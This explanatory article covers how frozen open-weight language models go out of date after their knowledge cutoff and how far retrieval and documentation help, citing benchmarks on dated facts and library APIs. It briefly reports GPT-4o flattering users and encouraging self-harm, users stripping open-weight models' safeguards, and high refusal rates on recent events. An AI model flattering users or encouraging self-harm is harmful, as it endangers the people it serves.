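# Knowledge cutoffs in frozen AI models: how they go out of date and how far retrieval makes up for it

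## What is a knowledge cutoff, and what stays fixed in a released model?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, which the developer finishes gathering before the training run starts. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing published is included in that collection.

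Software, laws and governments keep changing after a model's knowledge cutoff. The model becomes stale as statements that were true when training ended become false and new information appears that it lacks. People who use a hosted product such as ChatGPT seldom face this problem for long, because the company connects the model to a search engine and eventually replaces it. A frozen model, whose weights receive no further training after release, can only become more stale.

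### How text becomes weights

A model's weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units in a neural network. Larger models have billions of them. Developers set these numbers in a first stage called pretraining, which takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and runs through billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

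The exercise itself is simple. The training program takes a passage, covers up the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and uses the current weights to compute a probability for every candidate. Then it looks at the token that really came next. If the passage runs "The capital of Germany is" and the weights give "Berlin" a probability of only 20%, an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have raised the figure. Over the whole of the training text, the program looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

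− Σ log P(token | all preceding tokens; θ)

Each token adds one term to the sum. The term is close to zero if the weights make the token nearly certain and large if they make it improbable.

Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, without measuring whether the text is true or recording its date. Because the text contains many statements about the world, weights that predict it well also encode much of what it says. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) treats this as a kind of compression that loses detail, stays static after training and is hard to audit or update precisely. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without consulting a document. This knowledge isn't stored as separate entries, so an editor can't find the cell that holds the word "Berlin" and overwrite it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk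 Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove or substantially change afterwards.

The end of the training text shows up in the facts a model can produce. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts that researchers had drawn out of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of 1 June 2024. About 2.7 million of these facts contained a date, and the number per year fell steeply around the cutoff. They included 232 deaths in 2024, but fewer than 20 of these were dated June or later, because the training text had run out. The cutoff is seldom perfectly sharp. Post-training, a second stage of refinement, can add newer material, and *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of where models' knowledge ends, found several partial cutoffs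 in some models. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge of a given subject actually extends, can therefore be some way from the date its developer states, often before it.

### Why a downloaded copy keeps its snapshot

Companies that host a model on their own servers can keep it current by training it further in small steps or giving it access to a database of recent facts. According to *LLMLagBench*, even these companies update their models sparingly, because retraining a large model is impractical and new data can damage what the model learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

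Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot replace or withdraw every copy. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Websites that host the file can delete it, which deters casual users, but copies on private disks remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that nobody can centrally monitor what happens to those copies.

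The developer cannot update released copies of a model, for the same reason it cannot recall them. It can publish a newer version but cannot make anyone install it. Given the same text and the same settings, a copy that runs in 2029 computes the same probabilities as it did on the day of release. The model's knowledge is usually already quite old by that day. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with knowledge that ends in mid-2024.

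Anyone with the data, hardware and skill can train a downloaded copy on newer text. This produces a different model with a later cutoff and leaves the original file unchanged. It also mixes the effect of the old knowledge ageing with the effect of the new training. Isolating the effect of ageing requires keeping the weights fixed, along with the hardware and the software around the model.

### Changeable facts, stable facts and skills

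A model's weights hold changeable facts, stable facts and skills, and not all of these go out of date. Changeable facts include who heads an agency, which version of a program is current and what the speed limit is. Stable facts include the boiling point of ethanol and the birthplace of a dead composer. Skills include reading code, making a plan, solving an equation and using a search tool.

Training does not label which facts can change. Sentences placing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon at Juventus and at Paris Saint-Germain arrive in shuffled order and look much like sentences naming two neighbours of France. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models nonetheless handle changeable facts differently. It used 35 kinds of fact from Wikidata, a public database, 13 of them changeable, and put about 47,000 queries to six small models of the 2023 generation. Llama-2,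 a model from Meta, scored 59.1 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer on stable facts that have one answer, 50.7 on stable facts that have several, and 26.6 on changeable ones. The scoring gave credit for matching any of the listed answers, so outdated replies probably don't explain the whole gap, and these models probably learned changeable facts less well to begin with. Their confidence gave little warning of this. In the version of Llama-2 that Meta had tuned for conversation, the average probability of the first word of the answer fell from 0.88 on single-answer stable facts to 0.79 on changeable ones, while the score fell from 56.4 to 32.1.

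Yet a simple classifier that read the networks' internal activity could tell changeable facts from stable facts that have several answers in 74 to 88% of cases, even for kinds of fact absent from its training data. A classifier that used only the wording of the query managed 60%. Current models are far stronger than these six, so the scores are of historical interest. The more important finding is that weights can encode that an office changes hands without encoding who holds it now.

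Models seem to learn skills differently from facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how much each of five million training documents contributed to the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Measuring a document's contribution exactly would mean retraining the model without it, which takes too much computation, so the study approximated how the probability of an answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. For factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, it almost never did. The influential documents for these problems tended to show a procedure, in formulas or code, and a document that helped with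 one problem usually helped with others of the same type, even when the numbers were different.

A model's knowledge of a fact may therefore depend on a few documents, while a skill draws a little from each of very many. The evidence covers only school mathematics, two modest models and a sample of their training text, so it may not apply to everything a model can do. But it fits the intuition that an election can make a statement false without affecting the method for solving an equation. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) suggests that methods are also more valuable than facts on hard problems. Its pilot experiment gave models either relevant facts (definitions, formulas, theorems) or relevant procedures (ways to break up the problem, ways to check a step). Both helped, and the procedures generally helped more. The paper's explanation is that models get stuck on difficult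 reasoning more often because they don't know how to proceed than because they lack a fact. The result concerns problems whose answers do not change from year to year, whereas answering a question about this month's tax rules depends entirely on having the current facts.

Of the three, only changeable facts can become false because the world has changed. Stable facts stay true, but the model's knowledge of them becomes incomplete, as when chemists publish a new reaction after the training text was collected. (When science corrects an error, the old statement was already false.) Skills are neither true nor false, but using them can depend on changeable facts, so the categories overlap in practice. To write a program, for example, a model needs both the lasting skill of programming and the exact name of a function in a code library, which may change.

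### Context, retrieval and agents

A running model has a second source of information besides its weights. The context is the text that it has in front of it while answering: the user's question, the conversation so far, any document somebody has pasted in. Retrieval means finding documents outside the model, by web search or in a stored collection, and placing them in the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the difference into two formulas. From its weights alone, a model gives answer *a* to question *q* with probability

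P(a | q; θ)

and with retrieval from a collection of documents the probability becomes

Σ P(a | q, d; θ) × R(d | q)

where the sum runs over the documents *d* and R(d | q) is the probability that the search returns *d* for that question. The same θ stands in both. Retrieval changes what the model reads and leaves the reader as it was, so a frozen model brings the skills of its training date to documents of any date.

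*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index could update the model's knowledge. *FreshLLMs* (2023) put Google Search results directly in the prompt and tested the method on 600 questions, some of them about fast-changing topics. Post-cutoff evidence, meaning evidence dated after the model's cutoff, sometimes contradicts what the weights contain. This is called a knowledge conflict, and the model's answer may follow either the evidence or the weights.

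An agent is a model that runs in a loop in which it calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. The tools may include a web browser, a file system or a command line. Ordinary software, often called scaffolding, connects them to the model. An agent with a browser can search without waiting for a person to supply the right page.

Two more terms come from computer security, where new information matters a great deal. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. It becomes a known vulnerability once somebody publicly discloses it, usually along with a patch, a correction that users then have to install. An unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is one that nobody has yet disclosed or patched, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A flaw can remain unknown for years and become a known vulnerability overnight, even though the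 program hasn't changed.

### A model from early 2026 in the year 2029

Someone who downloads an open-weight model with a knowledge cutoff in early 2026 soon after its release might still be running it in 2029, with the same weights, machine and agent software. By then, a lot will have happened that the weights do not contain.

Some changes are already scheduled. António Guterres's term as Secretary-General of the United Nations ends at the end of 2026. France elects a president in 2027, and Emmanuel Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. The United States inaugurates a new president in January 2029. Text from early 2026 mentions when these terms end, so the weights may well support the inference that the offices have changed hands, but they cannot supply the names of unexpected successors. The inference is weaker for ministers, judges and heads of agencies, who change on no fixed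 schedule. Legislatures will also have changed tax thresholds, licensing rules and criminal penalties, and courts will have struck down laws that the training text describes as in force.

Software changes faster. The programming language Python has a new version every autumn, so three will have appeared by the end of 2028. The thousands of packages built on it follow their own schedules, and some will have renamed or dropped functions that the model learned to use.

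The disclosed flaws are the only part of the list that somebody has tried to forecast. Each normally receives an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicts the number of entries. In February 2026 its median estimate for the year was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, as SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* reported. The medians for 2027 and 2028 were 51,018 and 53,289. The method had a good record, with an error of 7.48% on its yearly predictions in the 2025 forecast, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*. But by the end of April 2026 there were 6,420 (46.3%) more entries than expected. In June, Salivio (2026) reported the correction in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the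 AI epoch* (2026) attributed the surge partly to people using AI to find flaws.

Adding the revised figure for 2026, without its first months, to the older medians for 2027 and 2028 gives roughly 150,000 flaws that will become public by the start of 2029 but will be missing from the model's weights. Those medians date from before the surge, so the true number may well be higher. Many of these flaws will be in obscure products, but many will also be in code that was already public in early 2026, which the model may have read in training while the flaw was still unknown.

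The example raises two questions: how much of the loss retrieval can restore, and whether the loss limits harm. Almost everything on the list will be public, so an agent with a browser can look it up, but it has to search for the right thing and follow the page when the page contradicts its weights. On harm, Casper and colleagues observe that users of an open-weight model can switch off its external safeguards and train away its internal ones, and nobody can recall the model. Every copy still goes out of date without anyone acting, but how much this limits harm depends on how far a harmful use relies on facts that have changed since early 2026 rather than on chemistry and skills that have not.

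## How fast does a model's knowledge go out of date?

Some kinds of knowledge go out of date much faster than others. Two years after its training data ends, a model may give outdated answers about four in ten national leaders and still be right about almost every capital city. Measuring this loss of accuracy also requires knowing when it began, and the developer's published cutoff date is often an unreliable indicator of that.

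### Asking about dated events

The most direct way to find a model's cutoff is to ask it about events in date order and see where its answers start to go wrong. *LLMLagBench* does this with 1,713 questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items, and the benchmark keeps only those that nobody could have answered before the news came out. It excludes a question about when Rosh Hashanah began in 2022, for example, because any calendar gives the date in advance.

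A second language model compares each answer with the correct one and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. An algorithm called PELT then divides the scores, arranged by date, into periods. In its usual form, it chooses the break dates that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (score − average score of its period)² + β × (number of breaks)

Extra breaks always make the first part smaller, so the penalty β makes the algorithm add one only where the average really shifts. Nobody has to choose the number of breaks in advance.

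xAI's Grok-4 averages about 1.7 points until late 2024 and then drops steeply, which matches xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI says its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has knowledge up to mid-2024, but the model's average falls from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, so it had little knowledge of the two years before its release. When the testers asked the model for its cutoff, its output was September 2021.

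Other models lose their knowledge in stages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic states a cutoff of January 2025, which matches only the second drop. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. This is plausible because developers do train in stages, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 28.7% of the questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. If a refusal scores zero, the model averaged about 1.75 on the questions it did answer in both periods, so the increase in refusals accounts for the entire decline between them. The model may have refused more often because it knew less, or because its training made it cautious about recent events.

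The date of the break is also suspicious, because at least eleven models from nine companies have their first break in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a training stage in the same month. The questions may become harder at that point, or the companies may have used similar web data that contains less text from then on. Some fading before the final cutoff would be normal anyway. People keep writing about an event for years, so training data usually contains less about its last months than it would if the developer had collected it later.

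A refusal can warn a user that a model has reached the end of its knowledge, but many models seldom refuse. After its last break, the larger version of Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) declined 46.1% of questions. The smaller version (4 billion) declined 12.6% and mostly gave wrong answers, scoring 0.14 on average.

### Comparing versions of a document

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used a method that needs no questions. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted the text of each version. Their measure was perplexity:

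exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all preceding tokens) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss that training minimizes, averaged over the text's N tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Cheng and colleagues take the month whose versions of Wikipedia articles have the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model fits those versions best.

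This gave the expected date for three families of models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Their perplexity was lowest on text from that month. RedPajama, a more recent model, was trained on a March 2023 copy, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

The cause was old text in newer training data. Most training collections draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and an archive file from 2023 contains many pages with text from as far back as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. Developers run programs to delete duplicates, but these miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. Another model, FalconRW, was trained on data that excluded Wikipedia's own website, but it still fitted the Wikipedia of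 about January 2020 best because other websites had copied the articles.

A comparison of two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. Its developers trained one on the Pile, which includes its Wikipedia copy three times, and the other on a version of the Pile without the repeats. In the second model, the sharp minimum in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff was earlier. The balance of old and new copies therefore matters as well as the date of the newest one. If a law changed in 2021 but most pages in the training data describe the old version, the model may still give the old version even though the data runs to 2023. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and gets the 2022 tax code.

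### Which year the model treats as the present

A model's weights also imply a current year, which can be measured in two ways. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, first used verb tense. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The implied current year is the first for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future. Across 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

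By the same measure, the Wikipedia method was off by 2.71 years. Much of the difference arises because a model's knowledge of a subject can be much older than its newest training text, which is the effect Cheng and colleagues were looking for. Verb tense is a good guide to when the data ends, but perplexity is a better guide to how old a model's knowledge of a particular source is.

The second way is to ask for the current year directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues tracked the answers through the training of OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its data and intermediate versions. During pretraining, the answers were scattered, with averages between 2011 and 2016. They settled on 2023 only in post-training, when the developer trained the model on example conversations in which 2023 was the most common year. The year implied by verb tense had already moved to 2023 or 2024 in the second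 stage of pretraining.

The stated year and the implied year thus come from different parts of training. A prompt naming a different year changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases but the implied year in only 1.7%. The researchers also tried to infer the current year from models' factual knowledge but got no clear answer. This fits the evidence that one model can have several effective cutoffs, since its facts may not all belong to a single year.

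When a model from early 2026 runs in 2029, inserting today's date into the context is easy and lets the model state the date correctly. But the model may still phrase some things as if it were 2026.

### Early experiments on ageing

Before chatbots came into wide use, researchers had already shown that language models go out of date. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models with the same design on equal amounts of text. One model's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from 2018 and 2019. Both then had to predict other text from those two years. The out-of-date model's perplexity was 6.3% higher on one collection of news, 7.9% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the gap grew as the text got newer. The size of the gap depends partly on how much text from the test period the up-to-date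 model was trained on, which was 34.8% of its training text for the larger news collection and 6.3% for the smaller one.

To test longer gaps, the researchers kept the test articles from 2018 and 2019 and moved the training period back in six-month steps, until it ended in September 2012. This gave eleven training sets of equal size and eleven models. Perplexity kept rising as the gap grew, with no sign of levelling off. A model with 60% more parameters made better predictions overall but went out of date at the same rate, and by the end of 2019 the smaller, up-to-date model was making better predictions.

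Predictions of names and numbers deteriorated fastest, and predictions worsened faster on articles about politics and sport than on articles about lifestyle. The researchers also asked 438 questions about who held government posts in 2019, and accuracy fell substantially as the training data ended further from that year. But when they gave the models a news article from 2009 and asked questions that the article answered, a model trained up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained up to the end of 2009, so a gap of one year had not reduced the ability to read. These models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but retrieval can help because a model can use facts in a text it is given even if it didn't learn them in training.

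*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) tested models on individual facts, using 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements built from Wikidata. The statements covered things that change, such as a footballer's club or a company's owner, with the correct answer for each year from 2010 to 2020. A model trained on news from 2010 to 2018 scored 28.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers for those years, and 19.8 for 2019 and 2020. None of the models in the study could predict facts that changed after the training period, and the points they earned for the later years came from facts that had stayed the same.

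The study also found a kind of error that makes a model's knowledge seem older or newer than it is. If the training text covers many years and carries no dates, the model may give the most prominent answer instead of the correct one. Asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the model named Janet Yellen, who had left the post in 2018. It also named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years too early. Such errors were more common for facts that lasted less than five years. Attaching the year to each training text reduced these errors.

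### Officeholders, companies and official limits

Facts about who holds an office are convenient for tests of this kind, because Wikidata records when each person started and left. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, built a test called DyKnow from 130 facts about the leaders of 47 countries, the teams of 28 athletes and the heads of 23 companies and public organisations. The test looks up the correct answers on the day it is run, which was 18 December 2023 for the results below. Each cell gives the share of answers that were current, then the share that were once true but outdated. The rest were neither.

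| Model (year of release) | National leaders | Athletes' teams | Heads of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 23% / 45% | 25% / 36% | 42% / 37% |
| GPT-J (2021) | 41% / 47% | 36% / 50% | 46% / 37% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 54% / 43% | 54% / 32% | 71% / 12% |
| Llama 2 Chat (2023) | 46% / 42% | 50% / 36% | 67% / 21% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% / 12% | 61% / 25% | 79% / 4% |
| OLMo-1B (2024) | 28% / 44% | 54% / 36% | 46% / 33% |

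A model's year of release is a weak guide to how current it is. OLMo-1B was the newest of the six but very small, and it did worse on national leaders than GPT-J, which was three years older. Some answers were already outdated when the model was released. GPT-J came out in 2021 and placed Cristiano Ronaldo at Real Madrid, which he had left in 2018. The scoring also favored inconsistent models, because the testers asked each question in three wordings and counted the fact as current if any of the three answers was. GPT-J gave inconsistent answers to 75% of the questions and GPT-4 to 6%, so GPT-J benefited far more from the extra attempts.

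Laws and official limits are harder to test this way, because they differ between countries and a question may not say which country it means. In one case from *LLMLagBench*, the testers asked Llama 3.1, a Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed medical intervention. The model relied on higher US limits. It did not mention that 15 micrograms had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, or that its information might be out of date. The right answer depended on a rule that had just changed, but the question contained no date and nothing else that would obviously prompt a search.

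### Scores before and after the cutoff

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on older and newer claims. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models could judge whether claims were true or false without access to search. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025. (F1 combines how many of a model's verdicts are correct with how many of the relevant claims it catches.) The correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell from 0.405 to −0.022, which is no better than guessing. The F1 score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released more recently, fell only from 72.91% to 64.36%.

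It would be a mistake to read GPT-4o's drop as the share of its knowledge that had expired. If random guessing earns about 50%, a fall from 70% to 49% wipes out almost everything the model could do on such claims. The two sets of claims also differ in more than age:

- **Difficulty.** The test includes timeless claims, such as which eye colour is most common, which the researchers took from older collections. These probably fall mostly into the earlier group, while the 2025 group probably consists of rumours and news. Over all dates, GPT-4o scored 58.22% on general knowledge and 49.01% on reported events, so a change in the mix would lower its score even if its knowledge had not aged.
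- **Dates.** A rumour from 2025 may concern something that happened in 2015. Conversely, a fact-checking website may have published its verdict on an older claim before the cutoff, in which case the model may remember the verdict without having to judge the claim.
- **The dividing line.** The researchers used the same dates for all seven models, whose training data ended at different times. The 2025 claims were therefore further beyond the cutoff for some models than for others.

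Refusals complicate the comparison further, because GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 7.53% of the older claims and 29% of the newer ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dated from 2007 to 2024. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.31%, but declined to judge 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure can only refer to the claims it judged, so it was right about roughly 42% of the total. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 was less accurate, at 62.73%, but it declined only about 10% of the claims and was right about roughly 56% of the total. If a model declines the hardest recent claims, its accuracy on the rest can even be higher after its cutoff than before.

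All the models also misjudged factual-sounding claims more often than claims that sounded like opinions. A period with more opinion-like claims would therefore look easier, regardless of what the models knew about it.

A frozen model's answers don't change, so for a cleaner test, researchers could record them once and mark them again each December against an updated answer key. Difficulty, wording and refusals would stay the same, so any fall in the score would be due to changes in the world. DyKnow's design would suit this well because it looks up the correct answers on the day of the test.

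### Why there is no single half-life

*EvoWiki*, another test of changing knowledge, divides facts into stable, evolved and new. Stable facts have not changed since the training data ended, evolved facts now have a different answer, and new facts have appeared since. A simple formula can describe how stable facts become evolved ones.

Suppose that facts of kind *i* change at a rate λᵢ per year. In a short time dt, a fact of this kind changes with probability λᵢ × dt and stays true with probability 1 − λᵢ × dt. Multiplying these small survival probabilities together over *t* years gives exp(−λᵢ × t). If kind *i* makes up a share wᵢ of all the facts in question, the share that is still true after *t* years is:

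S(t) = Σ wᵢ × exp(−λᵢ × t)

We can estimate some of these rates very roughly from the results of Mousavi and colleagues. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, 2.2 years before the test. Of its answers about national leaders that were either current or outdated, 56% were current, which implies a rate of about 0.26 per year. GPT-4's data ended in April 2023, and its answers imply a rate of 0.20. National leaders would then change every four or five years on average, which seems about right. For heads of organisations, the two models give rates of 0.07 and 0.08, or one change in about 13 years. For athletes, the estimates differ widely (0.21 and 0.54), probably because there were only 28 athletes and because players change clubs at particular times of the year. All these rates may be a little too high, since some of the outdated answers were probably already wrong at the cutoff.

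In this example, which uses invented shares and rates, 20% of the facts somebody needs change at a rate of 0.7 per year, as some software interfaces might. Another 30% change at a rate of 0.07 per year, like the heads of organisations. The other 50% never change.

| Years since the cutoff | Fast kind still true | Slow kind still true | Constant kind | Total still true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
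| 1 | 9.9% | 28.0% | 50.0% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26.1% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 24.3% | 50.0% | 76.8% |

The share of facts still true falls by 12 percentage points in the first year, 7 in the second and 4 in the third. The loss slows because most of the facts that change quickly have already changed. Someone who measured only the first year and assumed a constant rate would calculate a half-life of 5.4 years and predict that 68% of the facts would still be true after three years. The actual figure is 77%, and the share never falls to half.

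The half-life of a model's knowledge also depends on what people ask, because different questions need different shares of fast-changing, slow-changing and constant facts. Another user of the same model might need 80% fast-changing facts, 20% slow-changing ones and no constant ones. Half of what this person needs would be out of date after about 1.3 years, and only 26% would still be true after three. A student who asks about geometry would notice no ageing.

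The formula assumes that a fact is equally likely to change at any moment, whereas elections and football transfers follow a schedule. It ignores the occasional fact that changes back, as when a politician returns to a former office. It also assumes that everything the model knew was correct at the start, and that time is measured from the effective cutoff for each subject, which may be a year or more before the stated one.

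The formula doesn't cover new facts, such as a security flaw disclosed in 2028. The share of old facts that are still true may level off after a few years, as it does in the table, while the number of new facts the model has never seen keeps growing.

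## What happens to a frozen model's code when software changes?

Programmers build most software from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. A library's interface, or API (application programming interface), consists of its functions' names, the parameters they accept and the results they return. A frozen model writes code for the interfaces in its training data, but maintainers keep changing them, so some of the model's calls stop working. An outdated call often fails as soon as somebody runs it, which makes it easier to notice than an outdated answer about a head of government, which looks just like a correct one.

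### How a remembered call goes wrong

The simplest case is a function that no longer exists. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to offer a histogram function, which divides a range into intervals and counts how many numbers fall into each. A model that learned from older code might write:

```
import scipy
counts, edges = scipy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3], bins=3)
```

On a recent version of SciPy, this program stops with an AttributeError, a message that the module scipy has no attribute called histogram. The function of the same name in NumPy, a related library, does the same job, so the repair is short:

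```
import numpy
counts, edges = numpy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3], bins=3)
```

The program now runs and finds one number in the first interval, two in the second and one in the third. Maintainers usually deprecate a function before they remove it, which means it keeps working for a few versions but may print a warning. A user who overlooks the warning won't know that the model's old code is about to break.

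Changes to a function's parameters are harder to spot because the function's name stays the same. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that called a function from w3lib, a library for handling web pages, with a parameter named `base_url`. The installed version expected `baseurl`, so the program stopped with a TypeError. Other changes produce no error. In 2019, the machine-learning library scikit-learn raised the default number of decision trees in its random forests from 10 to 100. Programs that relied on the default kept running but gave different results.

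A model can also miss a new function that does the job better than the one it knows. NumPy 2.0, released in June 2024, added `unique_values`, which returns the distinct values in a list. A model with an earlier cutoff will write the older `numpy.unique`, which still works, so nothing prompts the model or its user to look for a newer function.

### How well models know different versions

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier measurements of the problem. Wang and colleagues studied eight Python libraries and found that models used deprecated functions 25 to 38% of the time. On GitChameleon 2.0, which tests whether models can write code for a particular library version, the best models succeeded on only 48 to 51% of the tasks.

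For newer models, the most detailed evidence comes from Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*. They tracked the public functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions and separated stable functions, which never changed, from evolving ones, which the maintainers had added, removed or altered. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of functions were evolving. Thirteen models then answered about 124,000 questions without any tools. They had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or write out a function's parameters from memory. These are the average scores, out of 100, of the best models:

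| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Scores on evolving functions fell from older software versions to newer ones, while scores on stable functions stayed flat. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall, but their scores declined at the same rate. Letting three of the models reason at length before answering questions about PyTorch also raised their scores without slowing the decline.

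According to Cipollone and colleagues, closeness to the knowledge cutoff doesn't explain the pattern. A more likely reason is that the training text contains far more code for older versions than for the latest one, much like the imbalance that *Dated Data* found in copies of Wikipedia. The gap of 6 to 11 points therefore arises largely within the period that the models' training text covers. The gap is probably larger for versions released years after the cutoff, of which the model has seen no examples.

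Telling the models which version to use changed some of their answers but left their accuracy about the same, because they had not learned which functions belong to which version. Giving them a description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Part of this gain has nothing to do with versions, since the surrounding code often leaves unclear which function the programmer wanted, and the description clarifies this.

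A library change affects a frozen model's code only if the computer it is working on has the new version. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the libraries they need, and many of the listed versions were well behind the latest release. In 2029, a model from early 2026 may still have accurate knowledge of the software on a machine that nobody has updated since 2025.

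Models can also do worse with very old library versions. Le-Anh and colleagues tested 316 programming tasks with both an older and a newer set of libraries. Given no information about the libraries, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 26.65% of the tasks with the older set and 36.84% with the newer one. This looks like the opposite of the *LibEvoBench* result, but the two tests cover different libraries and kinds of task. Together they suggest that a model does best with the versions that were common in its training text and worse with older or newer ones.

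### How well models use new documentation

The obvious remedy for a model that doesn't know about a change is to describe the change to it. Ashik and colleagues tested this with 270 updates to popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023. Of these, 45 removed or deprecated a function, 128 modified one, and 97 added one. Eleven models whose training data ended before that date had to write a short program for each update. They received either a brief note describing the change or the note and the function's full documentation.

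The researchers scored the programs in two steps. First, another language model judged whether each program made at least some use of the update. Its judgments matched those of human checkers in 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the programs that passed, using the library version that introduced the change. The executable rate covers only these programs, because a program that ignores the update might still run by using an unrelated old function. The last column below covers all 2,970 programs in each setting, to show how often the whole task succeeded.

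| What the model received | Used the update | Ran, among those that used it | Used it and ran, among all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief note | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Note and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, plus instructions to reason and check | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

The bottom row and the last column are derived from the study's results for each model. The middle columns give equal weight to removals, modifications and additions, so multiplying them doesn't give exactly the last column. In the bottom row's setting, the models had to reason through the documentation before writing a program, then check the program against the documentation without running it. Ashik and colleagues report that this raised the executable rate by 11.33% in relative terms, which is about 7.5 percentage points. About four fifths of the increase came from the checking and the rest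 from reasoning first.

Modified functions were the hardest. Even with documentation, only 58.19% of the programs that used the modification ran. This is probably because a model has to pick another name when a function is removed, but can still make the familiar call with the familiar parameters when a function is modified. Documentation sometimes made results worse. For CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model from 2023, the executable rate on modified functions fell from 41.90% with the brief note to 14.29% with the documentation added. The rate rose to 64.17% when the model also had to check its work.

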